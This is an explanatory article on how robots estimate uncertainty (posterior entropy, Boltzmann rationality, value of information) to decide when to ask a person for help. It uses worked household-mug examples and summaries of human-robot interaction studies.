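# Posterior entropy and other uncertainty measures for robots that ask for help

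## What it means for a robot to know that it does not know

Uncertainty estimation in robotics means giving a robot's conclusions a number that indicates how far to trust them. A robot that works near people can use this number to decide when to stop and ask somebody before it acts. Posterior entropy, one of the older measures, describes how widely a robot's probabilities are spread over the possibilities it is considering. Engineers have since added other measures, such as the disagreement between several trained models, partly because posterior entropy is hard to compute for the large neural networks that now control many robots.

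A household robot has washed a mug and has to put it away. The owner might want it in the cupboard with the other mugs or on a hook by the coffee machine, and nothing the robot can see indicates which. It can guess and be wrong half the time, or it can ask, which takes the owner a few seconds. To choose sensibly, it needs an internal quantity that is high in situations like this and low when the answer is clear. Here, "knowing that it does not know" means only that this quantity tends to be high when the robot would make a mistake without help.

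### Four things to be unsure of

This robot might be wrong about where the mug goes, and it might also have an incomplete picture of the world, for instance because the kettle blocks its view of the hook. *The Role of Predictive Uncertainty and Diversity in Embodied AI* (Senanayake, 2024) gives the example of a rover that cannot see the pits behind a boulder, and lists common causes of such gaps, including sensor error, fog and clutter. A second look or a second sensor sometimes fills these gaps.

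Uncertainty about what the owner wants is a separate matter. Senanayake counts human intentions among the things a robot can only partly observe. An extra camera won't reveal a preference the owner has never acted on, but the owner can tell the robot about it.

The gap in the robot's knowledge can also lie in its policy, the rule (often a neural network) that maps what the robot observes to what it does. The robot may know where the mug goes and see the hook clearly, yet still be about to drop the mug because its training included no handle of this shape. Asking where the mug goes would not help. Someone has to take over the arm for a moment or show the robot how to hang the mug.

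The robot's model of the situation may also be wrong. Suppose the mug is cracked and the owner wants it in the bin. A robot programmed with only two destinations, the cupboard and the hook, will divide its probability between them whatever it sees, and it can become nearly certain of one. Statisticians call this misspecification, and it is hard to detect from the robot's own probabilities.

The distinctions matter because the remedies differ. In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) built a system that uses a similar division to separate situations where the robot is confident, the task is ambiguous, or the policy is incapable. The system uses people's interventions during operation to train a correction to the existing policy. In simulation and on hardware, it needed fewer burdensome interventions than the comparison methods.

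### A belief and its entropy

A Bayesian robot handles doubt about where the mug goes by giving each hypothesis a probability. The set of hypotheses, here cupboard and hook, is its hypothesis space. The starting probabilities are the prior, and with no evidence yet they are 0.5 each. Then the owner leaves the mug on the counter right below the cupboard. To use this evidence, the robot needs a likelihood, which is the probability of the evidence under each hypothesis. Perhaps an owner who wants the mug in the cupboard leaves it on that spot nine times in ten, and an owner who wants it on the hook does so one time in ten. Multiplying prior by likelihood gives 0.45 and 0.05, and dividing both by their sum gives 0.9 and 0.1. These probabilities are the posterior, which roboticists also call the robot's belief. When more evidence comes in, the old posterior serves as the new prior.

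Entropy turns the belief into a single number. For hypotheses with probabilities p₁ to pₙ it is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where the sum runs over all the hypotheses and the base-2 logarithm makes the unit the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, since each side contributes 0.5 × 1. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322, or about 0.47 bits. The belief about the mug went through exactly these values, from 1 bit before the owner put it down to 0.47 after. The entropy is zero when one hypothesis has all the probability and reaches its maximum when all are equally likely.

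Senanayake points out that entropy depends only on the probabilities of the outcomes. A belief of 0.9 and 0.1 has an entropy of 0.47 bits whether the robot is holding a mug or somebody's medication. Any rule for when to ask for help therefore has to account for the stakes separately.

We also can't tell from a high score alone why the robot is unsure. If the owner has a fixed preference that the robot hasn't learned yet, the uncertainty is epistemic, meaning it comes from missing knowledge, and one answer removes it. If the owner uses the cupboard and the hook about equally, on a whim, the uncertainty is aleatoric, meaning it comes from real variation in the owner's choices, and even a year of watching would not make the next choice predictable. In both cases, a robot predicting where the owner will put the mug gives each place a 50% probability, so the entropy is 1 bit. But a question about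 the owner's habits is worth asking only if the owner has a fixed preference.

All of this assumes that the probabilities can be trusted. Calibration is the agreement between stated uncertainty and the observed frequency of error. When a calibrated robot reports 90% confidence, it is right about nine times in ten. Calibration tends to get worse under distribution shift, when the conditions of use differ from those in the training data. Senanayake gives the example of a car trained only on data from Arizona that then has to drive through snow in Boston, and he cites a comparison by Ovadia and colleagues in which uncertainty estimates got worse as the data shifted. Calibration is also at risk when a robot has only partial evidence. In *Decision-Aware Uncertainty Evaluation of Vision-Language Model-Based Early Action Anticipation*, Du, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested models that recognise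 a human action from only its beginning, because a robot in a shared workspace that commits too early to a confident guess can get in the person's way or cause harm.

### From a score to a request

A calibrated belief still does nothing by itself. The robot has to represent its uncertainty, reduce it to a score, compare the score with a threshold or with the cost of asking, put a question to someone, and learn from the answer. Each step can fail in two directions. Either the robot acts in silence when it should have asked, or it asks when it had no need to. For the mug, the faults look like this:

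| Step | Fault that leads to silence | Fault that leads to needless questions |
|---|---|---|
| Represent | The list lacks the place the owner wants, and the evidence happens to favour a wrong one | The list includes places nobody would use, such as the oven, and these keep some probability |
| Score | An overconfident model gives a wrong answer a low entropy | The score treats the owner's whims as missing knowledge |
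| Compare | The threshold is too high | The threshold is too low for a mistake that costs almost nothing |
| Ask | The owner does not notice the question, and the robot carries on | The question does not bear on the doubt, so the doubt remains and the robot asks again |
| Learn | The robot mishears the answer and takes it as settled | The robot does not store the answer and asks again tomorrow |

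Whitney, Rosen and colleagues deliberately produced both kinds of failure in *Reducing Errors in Object-Fetching Interactions through Social Feedback*. Their robot inferred from speech and pointing which item a person wanted from a table holding two bowls, two markers and two spoons. Sixteen people made 54 requests each. For a third of the requests, the robot asked no questions. For another third, it asked at least one question and kept asking until it was 95% confident. For the rest, it weighed a penalty of 6 points for each question against a penalty of 12.5 for choosing the wrong item and a reward of 10 for choosing the right one.

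When identical items lay side by side and the person stood farther away, the selective robot was 11.1% more accurate than the silent one. When the items lay well apart, all three versions were more than 97% accurate, and the selective robot saved 3.28 seconds per request compared with the robot that always asked. The silent robot also lost time because it was sometimes unsure and could only wait for more evidence, while the person, who had no sign that it needed any, waited too.

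The robot that always asked had trouble understanding the answers because its speech recogniser repeatedly turned "yes" into "hand". Each extra question therefore risked corrupting its belief. Whitney and colleagues had assumed that a person's reply would match the truth 99% of the time, which may be realistic for what people say but was too high given the speech recognition errors. They blame these errors for the robot's lower average accuracy in the crowded layout, although the difference from the selective robot was not statistically significant (p = 0.14). In the IEEE Spectrum article *Robot Knows the Right Question to Ask When It's Confused*, Ackerman described the selective robot as both the fastest and the most accurate, which is true of the averages over the two layouts but not of every comparison within them. *Knowing When to Ask* (2026) still uses the two extremes as baselines,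 comparing a selective planner with one that never queries the human and one that queries every uncertainty.

### From dialogue robots to neural policies

Researchers have used belief entropy to govern a robot's questions since at least 2000. *Spoken Dialogue Management Using Probabilistic Reasoning*, by Roy, Pineau and Thrun, describes Florence Nightingale, or Flo, a prototype nursing-home robot that could tell the time, read out medication schedules and television listings, and drive to the kitchen or the bedroom. Flo's speech recognition was poor because its microphone was on the robot, away from the speaker and exposed to background noise. Roy and colleagues therefore treated the user's intention as hidden and had Flo keep a belief over 13 possible states, which it updated after each utterance. Their computers could not find the best action for every possible belief, so they reduced each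 belief to its most likely state and its entropy, and planned an action for every such pair.

In one conversation with a real user, the entropy was 1.375 bits after a noisy question about what was on NBC, and Flo asked the user to confirm the channel. The user said yes, the entropy dropped to 0.062 bits, and Flo read out the listing. But Flo had no single entropy cut-off for asking questions. It asked "where?" at 0.864 bits after a garbled order to move, and later in the same conversation it correctly set off for the kitchen at 1.184 bits. The plan depended on what the user most probably wanted as well as on the entropy, and on rewards that penalized a trip to the wrong room much more heavily than a wrong announcement.

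Three people tried Flo with this planner and with a conventional one that ignored uncertainty about the user's intention. For a user whose speech the robot recognised poorly, errors fell from 0.825 per request to 0.1, although requests took longer to complete. Roy and colleagues regarded the trial as preliminary. They reported that the planner was "overly cautious", asking too many verification questions, and extremely sensitive to parameters that they had set by hand. To reduce the caution, they proposed penalising each further question more heavily as a dialogue went on, which would change the comparison step but not the entropy.

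Flo's successors chose their questions more carefully. *Toward Information Theoretic Human-Robot Dialog* (Tellex, Thaker and colleagues, 2012) describes a robot that estimated its uncertainty about what each phrase of a command referred to, then asked about the most uncertain phrase instead of requesting the whole command again. It combined the command, question and answer in one probabilistic model.

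Large language models then took over much of the planning. In KnowNo, a method from Princeton University and Google, a language model proposes the robot's next step. Conformal prediction determines when the robot asks for help, using observed errors to decide how many options to keep open. Princeton Engineering's *How do you make a robot smarter?* (2024) gives the example of a robot told to pick up a bowl. The order is clear if there is one bowl on the table, but the robot asks a question if there are five. The method suits a planner that chooses among a few options described in words.

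Many newer robots have no such menu. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a neural-network policy that takes camera images and a verbal instruction and outputs movements. In *INSIGHT*, Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald (2025) explain that KnowNo does not transfer directly because some VLAs produce a movement as a long string of tokens, the small units of output that language models also use. Errors often build up gradually as drift or misalignment, with no single wrong choice for a monitor to catch. They trained a small second network to predict from each token's uncertainty, including its entropy, when the robot needs help. This entropy measures the spread of probability over the next token, whereas posterior entropy measures the spread over hypotheses about what the person wants.

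In her 2024 research statement, *Towards Proactive Robot Learners that Ask for Help*, Michelle Zhao wrote that Bayesian approaches measure uncertainty through posterior entropy, which her own early work had relied on. In a simulated cooking task, her robot blended several policies, each suited to a different guess about what its partner valued, and weighted them by how likely each guess was. In a later project, the robot planned ahead to gather information and avoided hasty actions that would have limited the person's choices. But these methods relied on low-dimensional policies. She called quantifying the uncertainty of the "black box" policies produced by imitation and reinforcement learning "an open challenge".

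Part of the difficulty is the number of hypotheses. If three features describe an owner's preferences, each with ten possible levels, there are 1,000 hypotheses and a robot can score them all. With twenty features there are 10²⁰, too many to score. Another difficulty is that a policy trained end to end maps images to movements without any list of hypotheses whose probabilities one could read off. Ensembles, groups of separately trained models whose disagreement is used to estimate uncertainty, do not need such a list, but Zhao argued that their estimates quickly lose calibration when conditions or the user's intentions change. She proposed correcting the estimates with the feedback people give while the robot operates, as her method ConformalDAgger does for robots that learn from an expert's interventions.

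She also wrote in her statement that participants in her early studies still did not understand what the robot was unsure about. Two years later, Zhao (2026) reported in her doctoral dissertation, *Integrating Learning and Collaboration for Human-Robot Alignment*, that a robot's uncertainty and people's judgments of when it needs intervention are "only partially aligned". A robot can therefore estimate its own uncertainty well and still ask for help when the person beside it sees no need.

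## Computing a posterior over what the person wants, and its entropy

To compute the entropy of a robot's belief about what a person wants, the designer first lists the hypotheses, gives each one a prior probability, and chooses a model of how people act when a given hypothesis is true. The robot then updates the probabilities after every action it observes and computes the entropy of the updated distribution. The model of how people act causes most of the trouble, because an error in it can raise or lower the entropy and can't be detected from the entropy alone.

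### Three places for a mug

A robot is carrying a mug across a room, and its owner may want it in the dishwasher, on the shelf or on the desk. The designer has no reason to favour any place and gives each a prior of 1/3, so the entropy is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. Then the owner nudges the robot's arm towards the dishwasher. Under the designer's model, an owner gives this nudge with probability 0.6 if the mug belongs in the dishwasher, 0.3 if it belongs on the shelf nearby, and 0.1 if it belongs on the desk across the room. These probabilities add up to 1 only by coincidence, since each comes from a separate prediction of what the owner would do.

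Because the priors are equal, the posterior is also 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and its entropy is

H = 0.6 × 0.737 + 0.3 × 1.737 + 0.1 × 3.322 = 1.30 bits

After a second nudge of the same kind, the robot multiplies each probability by its likelihood again, which gives 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01. Dividing by their sum, 0.46, gives a posterior of 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, with an entropy of 0.86 bits. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives the number of equally likely hypotheses that would leave the robot just as unsure. That number falls from 3 to about 2.5 after the first nudge and 1.8 after the second.

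New evidence can raise the entropy. Suppose the owner's next nudge points towards the desk, with a likelihood of 0.6 for the desk and 0.1 for each of the other places. The probability of the dishwasher drops to 0.71, that of the desk rises to 0.12, and the entropy goes back up to 1.16 bits. With an asking threshold of 1 bit, the robot would carry on after the second nudge and stop to ask after the third.

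Multiplying the likelihoods treats the nudges as independent given the hypothesis. That is reasonable for separate nudges, but a force sensor might record one nudge as ten readings. A robot that counted each reading as a new nudge would reach 99.9% for the dishwasher and an entropy of about 0.01 bits after one nudge.

### From wants to actions

A designer cannot set likelihoods by hand for every action in every situation, but inverse reinforcement learning offers a general way to produce them. It treats a person's behaviour as evidence about a reward function, a rule that scores each situation by how much the person wants it. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) points out that infinitely many reward functions could explain the same behaviour, so behaviour alone rarely identifies the right one.

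In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), Ramachandran and Amir kept a probability distribution over reward functions instead of picking one, because different reward functions can explain the same behaviour. In their example, an expert keeps returning to a state from which the next move leads at random to that state or to either of two others. The expert could value any of the three and still behave the same way.

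To turn a reward function into a likelihood, they assumed that better actions are exponentially more likely. Roboticists call this the Boltzmann model:

P(a | s, θ) = exp(β Q(s, a, θ)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′, θ))

Here s is the situation, a is the person's action, θ is the hypothesis, and the sum runs over all the actions a′ the person could have taken. Q is the total reward, with later rewards discounted, that a person would collect by taking the action and then acting optimally. The rationality coefficient β sets how reliably people choose the best action. They choose at random when β = 0 and almost always choose the best action when β is large. At β = 1, an action whose Q is one unit higher than another's is about 2.7 times as likely to be chosen.

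The likelihoods for the mug fit this formula. If β is 1 and the nudge towards the dishwasher is worth 1.79 units to an owner who wants the mug there, 1.10 to one who wants it on the shelf and 0 to one who wants it on the desk, the exponentials are 6, 3 and 1. If the exponentials for the owner's three possible nudges, one towards each place, add up to 10 under every hypothesis, the likelihoods are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

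The denominator depends on the reward function, so it can differ between hypotheses. Ramachandran and Amir nevertheless absorb it into one overall constant. A robot that left it out would favour any hypothesis under which every action has a high value, whether or not that hypothesis predicts what the person did.

The prior is a modelling choice too. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform prior when the designer knows nothing about the rewards, a Gaussian or Laplacian prior when most states carry almost no reward, and a Beta prior when a few goal states carry nearly all of it. They tested the uniform prior on random problems with 10 to 1,000 states, using two imperfect simulated experts. One had stopped learning just short of the best policy, and the other planned only a limited number of steps ahead. Their method recovered the true rewards more accurately than an earlier algorithm that returns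 a single reward function.

### What the rationality coefficient does to the entropy

Doubling β squares the mug's likelihood ratio, so one nudge changes the robot's posterior as much as two identical nudges would at the original β. The table shows the posterior after one nudge towards the dishwasher for five assumed values of β.

| Assumed β | Dishwasher | Shelf | Desk | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
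| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.58 |
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.19 | 1.50 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 1.30 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.86 |
| 5 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.0001 | 0.20 |

The dishwasher has the highest probability for every β above zero, so the designer's choice of β matters little for a robot that only needs a best guess, but a great deal for one that uses the entropy to decide whether to ask. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) concludes more generally that the most likely reward may stay the same while the shape of the posterior changes strongly.

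Suppose the nudge was a slip and the mug belongs on the desk. With β set to 5, the robot assigns the desk a probability of about 1 in 8,000, and its posterior has an entropy of 0.20 bits. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* reports that whenever a person makes a suboptimal choice, the likelihood of the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β increases. The paper recommends erring toward a low β, because a low value protects against people's mistakes and still works well when they make none.

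That advice concerns the quality of the learned reward. A robot that asks for help will ask more questions if β is low. At β = 0.5, the entropy after one nudge is still 1.50 bits, so the robot may keep asking an owner who thinks the nudge made the answer clear.

People often make mistakes for reasons unrelated to what they want. Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, lists the difficulty of controlling a robot remotely, the number of ways a robot can move, and people's cognitive limits as reasons why demonstrations are rarely close to optimal. The right β therefore depends on the interface as well as the person. For the same owner, it may be higher when they point at a shelf than when they steer a robot arm with a joystick.

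Behaviour alone cannot determine β, because β multiplies Q, so doubling all the rewards and halving β predicts exactly the same actions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports that estimating β requires a calibration reward function, which in practice means a task where the designer already knows what the person wants. The model commonly fixes β at 1, but that number means little until the designer has also fixed the scale of the rewards. When the hypotheses fix the scale, the robot can estimate β as it goes, and a very low estimate can indicate that no hypothesis fits.

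The survey also describes a different safeguard, which assumes that the person follows the Boltzmann model 90% of the time and otherwise chooses completely at random. This keeps a single slip from nearly ruling out the right answer, however large β is. In the mug example with β = 5, it changes the posterior from 0.97, 0.03 and 0.0001 to 0.91, 0.06 and 0.03, and raises the entropy from 0.20 to 0.54 bits.

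Neither remedy helps when people err in a consistent direction. *Human irrationality* (2021) used simulations to compare a robot that knew how a person was irrational with one that always assumed the Boltzmann model with β = 10. The loss from assuming the wrong model of the person was much larger than the differences between the kinds of irrationality. In one example, a short-sighted person heads for a nearby reward because a better one lies beyond the few steps they look ahead. The robot that assumes the Boltzmann model concludes that the nearby reward is almost as good.

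The same problem arises when an owner keeps pushing the robot's arm aside to reach the sink, which is next to the dishwasher. The robot treats each push as more evidence for the dishwasher, so the entropy falls steadily as the posterior concentrates on a goal the owner never meant.

### Preferences on a continuous scale

A list of places cannot express matters of degree, such as how long a detour the robot should make to avoid carrying a wet mug over a laptop. Designers express such trade-offs with weights. Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh (2021), in *APReL*, a software library for learning rewards from people's preferences, score a whole movement ξ as

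R(ξ) = ω₁Φ₁(ξ) + ω₂Φ₂(ξ) + … + ω_dΦ_d(ξ)

Each Φ measures a known feature of the movement, such as its length or how close it comes to the laptop, and each ω is a weight the robot has to learn. Every possible set of weights is now a hypothesis. The library can use demonstrations to form a first belief about the weights, and then it updates the belief by Bayes' rule each time the person says which of several movements they prefer.

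Bıyık and colleagues note that a person's choice between two movements gives at most one bit of information. A robot that starts with 1,000 equally likely hypotheses, an entropy of about 10 bits, needs at least about ten such answers on average to settle on one, which is why the choice of question matters so much.

Scoring every combination of weights on a grid is practical only when the model has a few weights. Samplers avoid the grid by drawing sets of weights in proportion to their posterior probability.

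Ramachandran and Amir's sampler, PolicyWalk, starts from a random reward function and finds the best policy for it. It then proposes a neighbouring reward function, checks whether the policy is still the best one, and repairs it if not. The sampler moves to the new reward function if it is more probable than the old one, and otherwise moves with a probability equal to the new one's probability divided by the old one's. After many steps, the reward functions it has visited represent the posterior. Because the sampler uses only ratios of probabilities, it doesn't need the constant that makes the posterior add up to one, which is hard to compute.

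Ramachandran and Amir proved that the policy with the smallest expected loss under the posterior is the best policy for the posterior's mean reward function. A robot that only has to act can therefore average these samples and plan with the result, without knowing the posterior's entropy. It needs a measure of the spread only when it has an alternative to acting, such as asking.

Estimating the entropy from the samples is harder than estimating the average, because entropy is the average of −log₂ p over the posterior, and p includes the normalizing constant, which the sampler skipped. A designer can instead estimate the entropy by sorting the samples into bins and applying the usual formula to the share in each bin, or by fitting a Gaussian to the samples and using the known formula for its entropy.

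Both estimates can be badly wrong. Six weights with ten bins each make a million cells. If the belief is uniform, the true entropy over those cells is 19.9 bits, but 1,000 samples can occupy at most 1,000 cells, so the estimate cannot exceed 10 bits. Drawing too few samples would therefore make the robot look about 10 bits more certain than it is.

A fitted Gaussian tends to overstate the entropy instead. Ramachandran and Amir warn that these posteriors typically have several peaks. Suppose a weight is almost certainly near −1 or near +1, with a standard deviation of 0.05 around each. A single Gaussian also has to cover the empty middle, so it overstates the entropy by 3.3 bits.

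Sampling also takes more computation as the problem grows. Ramachandran and Amir's reward functions have a separate value for each state, so a problem with N states has N dimensions. They showed that, with a uniform prior and suitably scaled rewards, the number of steps PolicyWalk needs grows with N², and each step requires recomputing the values of actions. The linear formula helps because the robot learns one weight per feature instead of one reward per state, but the designer may have left out a feature the person cares about.

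Later methods reduce the computation. The sampler in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) needs a much simpler computation at each step, scales better than PolicyWalk on problems with discrete states, and also handles continuous ones. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces sampling with variational inference, which picks a convenient family of distributions and finds the member closest to the posterior. If the family has a formula for its entropy, estimating the entropy takes little extra computation, but the result is the entropy of the approximation, so any error in the approximation's shape affects the estimate.

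### Entropy in centimetres and in metres

For a continuous quantity, the sum in the entropy formula becomes an integral, −∫ p(x) log₂ p(x) dx, called differential entropy. Unlike the entropy of a discrete quantity, it depends on the units of measurement.

Suppose the robot knows that the mug goes on the shelf but is unsure how far along it. Its belief about the position is a Gaussian with standard deviation σ, whose differential entropy is

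h = ½ log₂(2πeσ²) ≈ 2.05 + log₂ σ

If σ is 1 centimetre and the software works in centimetres, the entropy is 2.05 bits. If the software works in metres, σ is 0.01 and the entropy is −4.60 bits. The robot knows the same amount about the shelf in both cases, but with an asking threshold of 0 bits, it would ask when working in centimetres and not in metres. For a position in three dimensions, the gap grows to about 20 bits. A negative value means only that the probability density is high when measured per metre.

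Reward weights have the same problem, and it is easier to overlook because they have no obvious unit. If a programmer measures the distance to the laptop in centimetres instead of metres, the weight on that distance becomes a hundred times smaller and its entropy falls by 6.64 bits. An entropy threshold tuned on one robot therefore doesn't carry over to another whose features use a different scale.

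Changes in entropy are safer to use than levels because they don't depend on the unit. If an answer shrinks the standard deviation from 4 centimetres to 1, the entropy falls by 2 bits whether the software stores metres or centimetres. A designer can also divide the range into bins of a width that matters for the task, such as 1 centimetre if a mug may miss its spot by that much, and compute the ordinary entropy over the bins. This entropy doesn't depend on the unit either.

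Often the best remedy is to turn the samples back into a short list. For each sampled set of weights, the robot works out where it would put the mug. If 780 of 1,000 samples lead to the dishwasher, 200 to the shelf and 20 to the desk, the entropy of the destination is 0.86 bits, whatever units the weights are in. This is a predictive entropy because it describes the robot's action after averaging over the posterior. It doesn't count differences between weights that send the mug to the same place, and asking about those would only waste the owner's time.

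Even for plain lists, how strict a threshold in bits is depends on the list's length, because one bit is a much larger share of the maximum possible uncertainty with three hypotheses than with a thousand.

### Two studies with human partners

Michelle Zhao tested an agent's beliefs about its partner in two studies with Reid Simmons and Henny Admoni. The earlier one, *Coordination With Humans Via Strategy Matching* (2022), used a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two players make and serve onion soup. They recorded pairs of people playing, grouped similar sequences of tasks into strategies, and trained one policy for each strategy. The software agent then watched its human partner, adjusted a weight for each strategy, and chose its action by a weighted vote of the policies.

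Zhao's 2024 research statement describes this as using Bayesian posterior entropy to measure uncertainty, but the published algorithm neither applies Bayes' rule nor computes an entropy. The algorithm scores each strategy by its error in predicting the partner's actions, with recent actions counting more. It then subtracts each strategy's share of the total error from 1 and rescales the results to add up to 1.

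These weights work for voting, but their entropy would be a poor trigger for questions. With three strategies, the rescaling divides by 2, so no weight can exceed 0.5 and the entropy can't fall below 1 bit, even if one strategy predicts the partner perfectly. If a designer treated the weights as a posterior and set the threshold for asking below 1 bit, the agent would never stop asking.

In the study, 125 online participants each played 60-second rounds in five kitchens, once with this adaptive agent and once with an agent trained on everybody's data together. Teams with the adaptive agent served significantly more orders in two kitchens, and there was no significant difference in the other three. People and the adaptive agent worked at the same time more often in four of the five kitchens, and participants rated the teamwork as more fluent in three.

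But participants preferred the adaptive agent in only one kitchen, and in another they preferred the agent it was compared with. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the differences may have been too subtle to notice, since the strategies led to similar behaviour in many situations. Observing an action can't distinguish between two hypotheses that both predict it, so a true posterior would also have stayed flat in those situations.

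The second study does keep a Bayesian posterior. In *Learning Human Contribution Preferences in Collaborative Human-Robot Tasks* (Zhao, Simmons and Admoni, 2023), a simulated robot and a partner cleared objects from a table. The objects differed in weight and fragility, and the heavy ones needed both partners at once. The robot knew the task and its own preferences, and had to learn which jobs its partner preferred. It also knew the partner's four reward values, but not which value went with which action. That leaves 24 hypotheses and a starting entropy of 4.58 bits. The correct hypothesis is guaranteed to be among the 24, but a robot in a real kitchen would have no such guarantee.

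To compute the likelihoods, the robot assumed a Boltzmann partner who expects the robot to make the best complementary move. The implementation simplified the action values to 0.9 for an action that is best under a hypothesis and 0.1 for any other. With β = 1, seeing the partner choose an action that is best under one hypothesis but not another multiplies the odds between the two by only 2.2. If the robot starts with an even belief over two hypotheses, one such choice shifts the probabilities to 0.69 and 0.31 and lowers the entropy from 1 bit to 0.89 bits.

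Zhao and colleagues tested two versions of this robot. One planned for the highest expected reward under its belief. The other also gave a bonus to actions that could lower the entropy. For each action, it calculated how much the entropy would fall if the partner's next move were the most informative one available. It dropped the bonus once the leading hypotheses predicted the same behavior from the partner.

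They illustrate the bonus with a dishwasher that holds three bowls and a cup. The robot prefers to handle the cup, so without the bonus it takes the cup immediately. Its partner then has only bowls to choose from, and the robot learns nothing about whether they wanted the cup. With the bonus, the robot takes a bowl first and the partner picks the cup, so the robot learns what its partner wants without asking. The team's total reward is 25 instead of 22.

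In 100 random versions of the table task, the bonus brought no significant improvement and lowered reward somewhat in the first round. It helped more consistently in a second game, where one player has to distract an enemy spaceship while the other shoots it. Having the right model of the partner mattered more than the bonus. Both versions did well with simulated partners who chose sensibly, but they did worse than a rival method when the partner acted like a teacher, deliberately choosing actions to inform the robot. The rival method was built on the assumption that the partner would do this.

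The robots always assumed β = 1, and their performance did not change as Zhao and colleagues varied the partner's true β. This need not conflict with the finding that the assumed coefficient matters a great deal, because they measured performance by the reward the team earned. A robot can earn the full reward with a belief that is far too flat, as long as the right hypothesis has the highest probability. The result is therefore little evidence that a designer can rely on comparing the entropy with a threshold.

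Five people then tried the task in a pilot study, too few for statistical tests. In the last of three rounds, teams earned 86% of the best possible reward with the information-seeking robot, 72% with the simpler version, 62% with maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, and 48% with the method built for partners who teach. Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning fits a single set of reward weights, so it doesn't track uncertainty about what the person wants. The entropy it maximises is that of its predictions about what people do.

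Participants also rated the information-seeking robot highest for having learned what they wanted. The survey asked about fluency, improvement, liking and perceived learning, but not whether people could tell what the robot was still unsure of. Zhao reported this gap in her statement the following year, and added that the robot's learned behaviour still often differed from what participants expected.

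## Deciding whether to ask, and which question

After the owner's first nudge, the robot with the mug gives the dishwasher a probability of 0.6, the shelf 0.3 and the desk 0.1, which is an entropy of 1.30 bits. A designer can have the robot ask whenever the entropy is above a threshold, which requires only the belief itself. A more demanding rule weighs the improvement an answer would bring against the burden of asking, so the designer has to assign a number to how bad each mistake would be. Many robots also choose their questions by information gain, the expected fall in entropy from the answer. Information gain ranks the questions but doesn't determine whether the best one is worth the person's time.

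### An entropy threshold in dialogue

In *Augmenting Knowledge through Statistical, Goal-oriented Human-Robot Dialog*, Amiri, Bajracharya and colleagues (2019) built a delivery robot that keeps a belief over which item a person wants and who should receive it. When the belief's entropy exceeds a threshold, the robot asks the person to reword the whole request. Below the threshold, a planner picks narrower questions, such as who the delivery is for or whether the item is a hamburger. The planner assigns a small penalty to each question and a large one to a wrong delivery.

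The threshold only detects conversations that have become so confused that a narrow question is unlikely to help. A planner that takes costs into account makes the finer decisions. Amiri and colleagues tried the system with 12 students and 103 online participants, but they were testing how well the robot learns new names and items, so the results don't isolate the effect of the entropy rule.

### What an answer is worth

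The value of information is the expected improvement in the robot's result if it hears an answer before acting. For a question Q with possible answers q, it is

VOI(Q) = Σ P(q) max E[U(a) | q] − max E[U(a)]

where the sum runs over the answers, U(a) is the utility of action a, and each maximum is over the robot's actions. The first term is how well the robot expects to do if it hears the answer and then picks the best action. The second is how well it expects to do by acting now. Asking pays when the difference exceeds the cost of the question.

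Suppose that putting the mug in the right place is worth 1 and putting it anywhere else is worth 0. Without asking, the robot's best action is to put the mug in the dishwasher, which is right with probability 0.6. If it asks where the mug goes and the owner's answer is always right, it succeeds every time. The answer is therefore worth 0.4, and the robot should ask if the burden of the question is less than 0.4 on the same scale.

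Narrower questions are worth less. The table compares the open question with three that the owner can answer with yes or no.

| Question | Information gain (bits) | Chance of success after the answer | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where does it go? | 1.30 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Does it go in the dishwasher? | 0.97 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Does it go on the shelf? | 0.88 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Does it go on the desk? | 0.47 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

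The question about the dishwasher carries more information than the one about the shelf, but the robot does equally well after either.

Unreliable answers lower the value of asking further. If the robot receives the owner's reply to the open question correctly only 80% of the time, with the errors split evenly between the other two places, it succeeds 80% of the time and the value drops from 0.4 to 0.2. An informative answer is worth nothing if it can't change the robot's choice. Suppose a child in the room knows whether the mug goes in the dishwasher, but is right only 60% of the time. A "no" from the child lowers the dishwasher's probability to 0.5, which is still above the shelf's 0.375, so the robot would use the dishwasher whatever the child said.

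Because entropy doesn't depend on the stakes, relying on it can make a robot ask when it shouldn't or fail to ask when it should. Suppose asking a question counts as a loss of 1. If the robot is about to empty a mug into the sink, and there is a 2% chance that the mug holds somebody's dissolved medication, a loss of 100, the entropy is only 0.14 bits. But the expected loss is 2, so the robot should ask. Now suppose the owner has a favourite among eight hooks, the robot has no idea which, and a wrong choice is a loss of 0.5. The entropy is 3 bits, but a random choice loses only 0.44 on average, so the robot should pick a hook without asking. No entropy threshold handles both cases correctly, since any threshold low enough to make the robot ask about the medication also makes it ask about the hooks.

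The value of a question also depends on what else the robot can do. If it could leave the full mug on the counter at a loss of 0.5, it would no longer need to risk the medication. The answer would then be worth 0.49, less than the loss from asking, so the robot should leave the mug there without asking.

*Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh, 2023) tested a value-of-information rule in a driving simulator. The simulated car learned beforehand how good each manoeuvre is for drivers with different preferences, and it kept a belief about its current driver's preferences. When the expected value of an answer rose above a threshold, the car asked the driver to choose between two manoeuvres, such as slowing down or changing lanes to overtake. A second version asked when it was uncertain enough about the value of its best manoeuvre, and its questions always compared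 the two manoeuvres it rated highest. A third asked at random.

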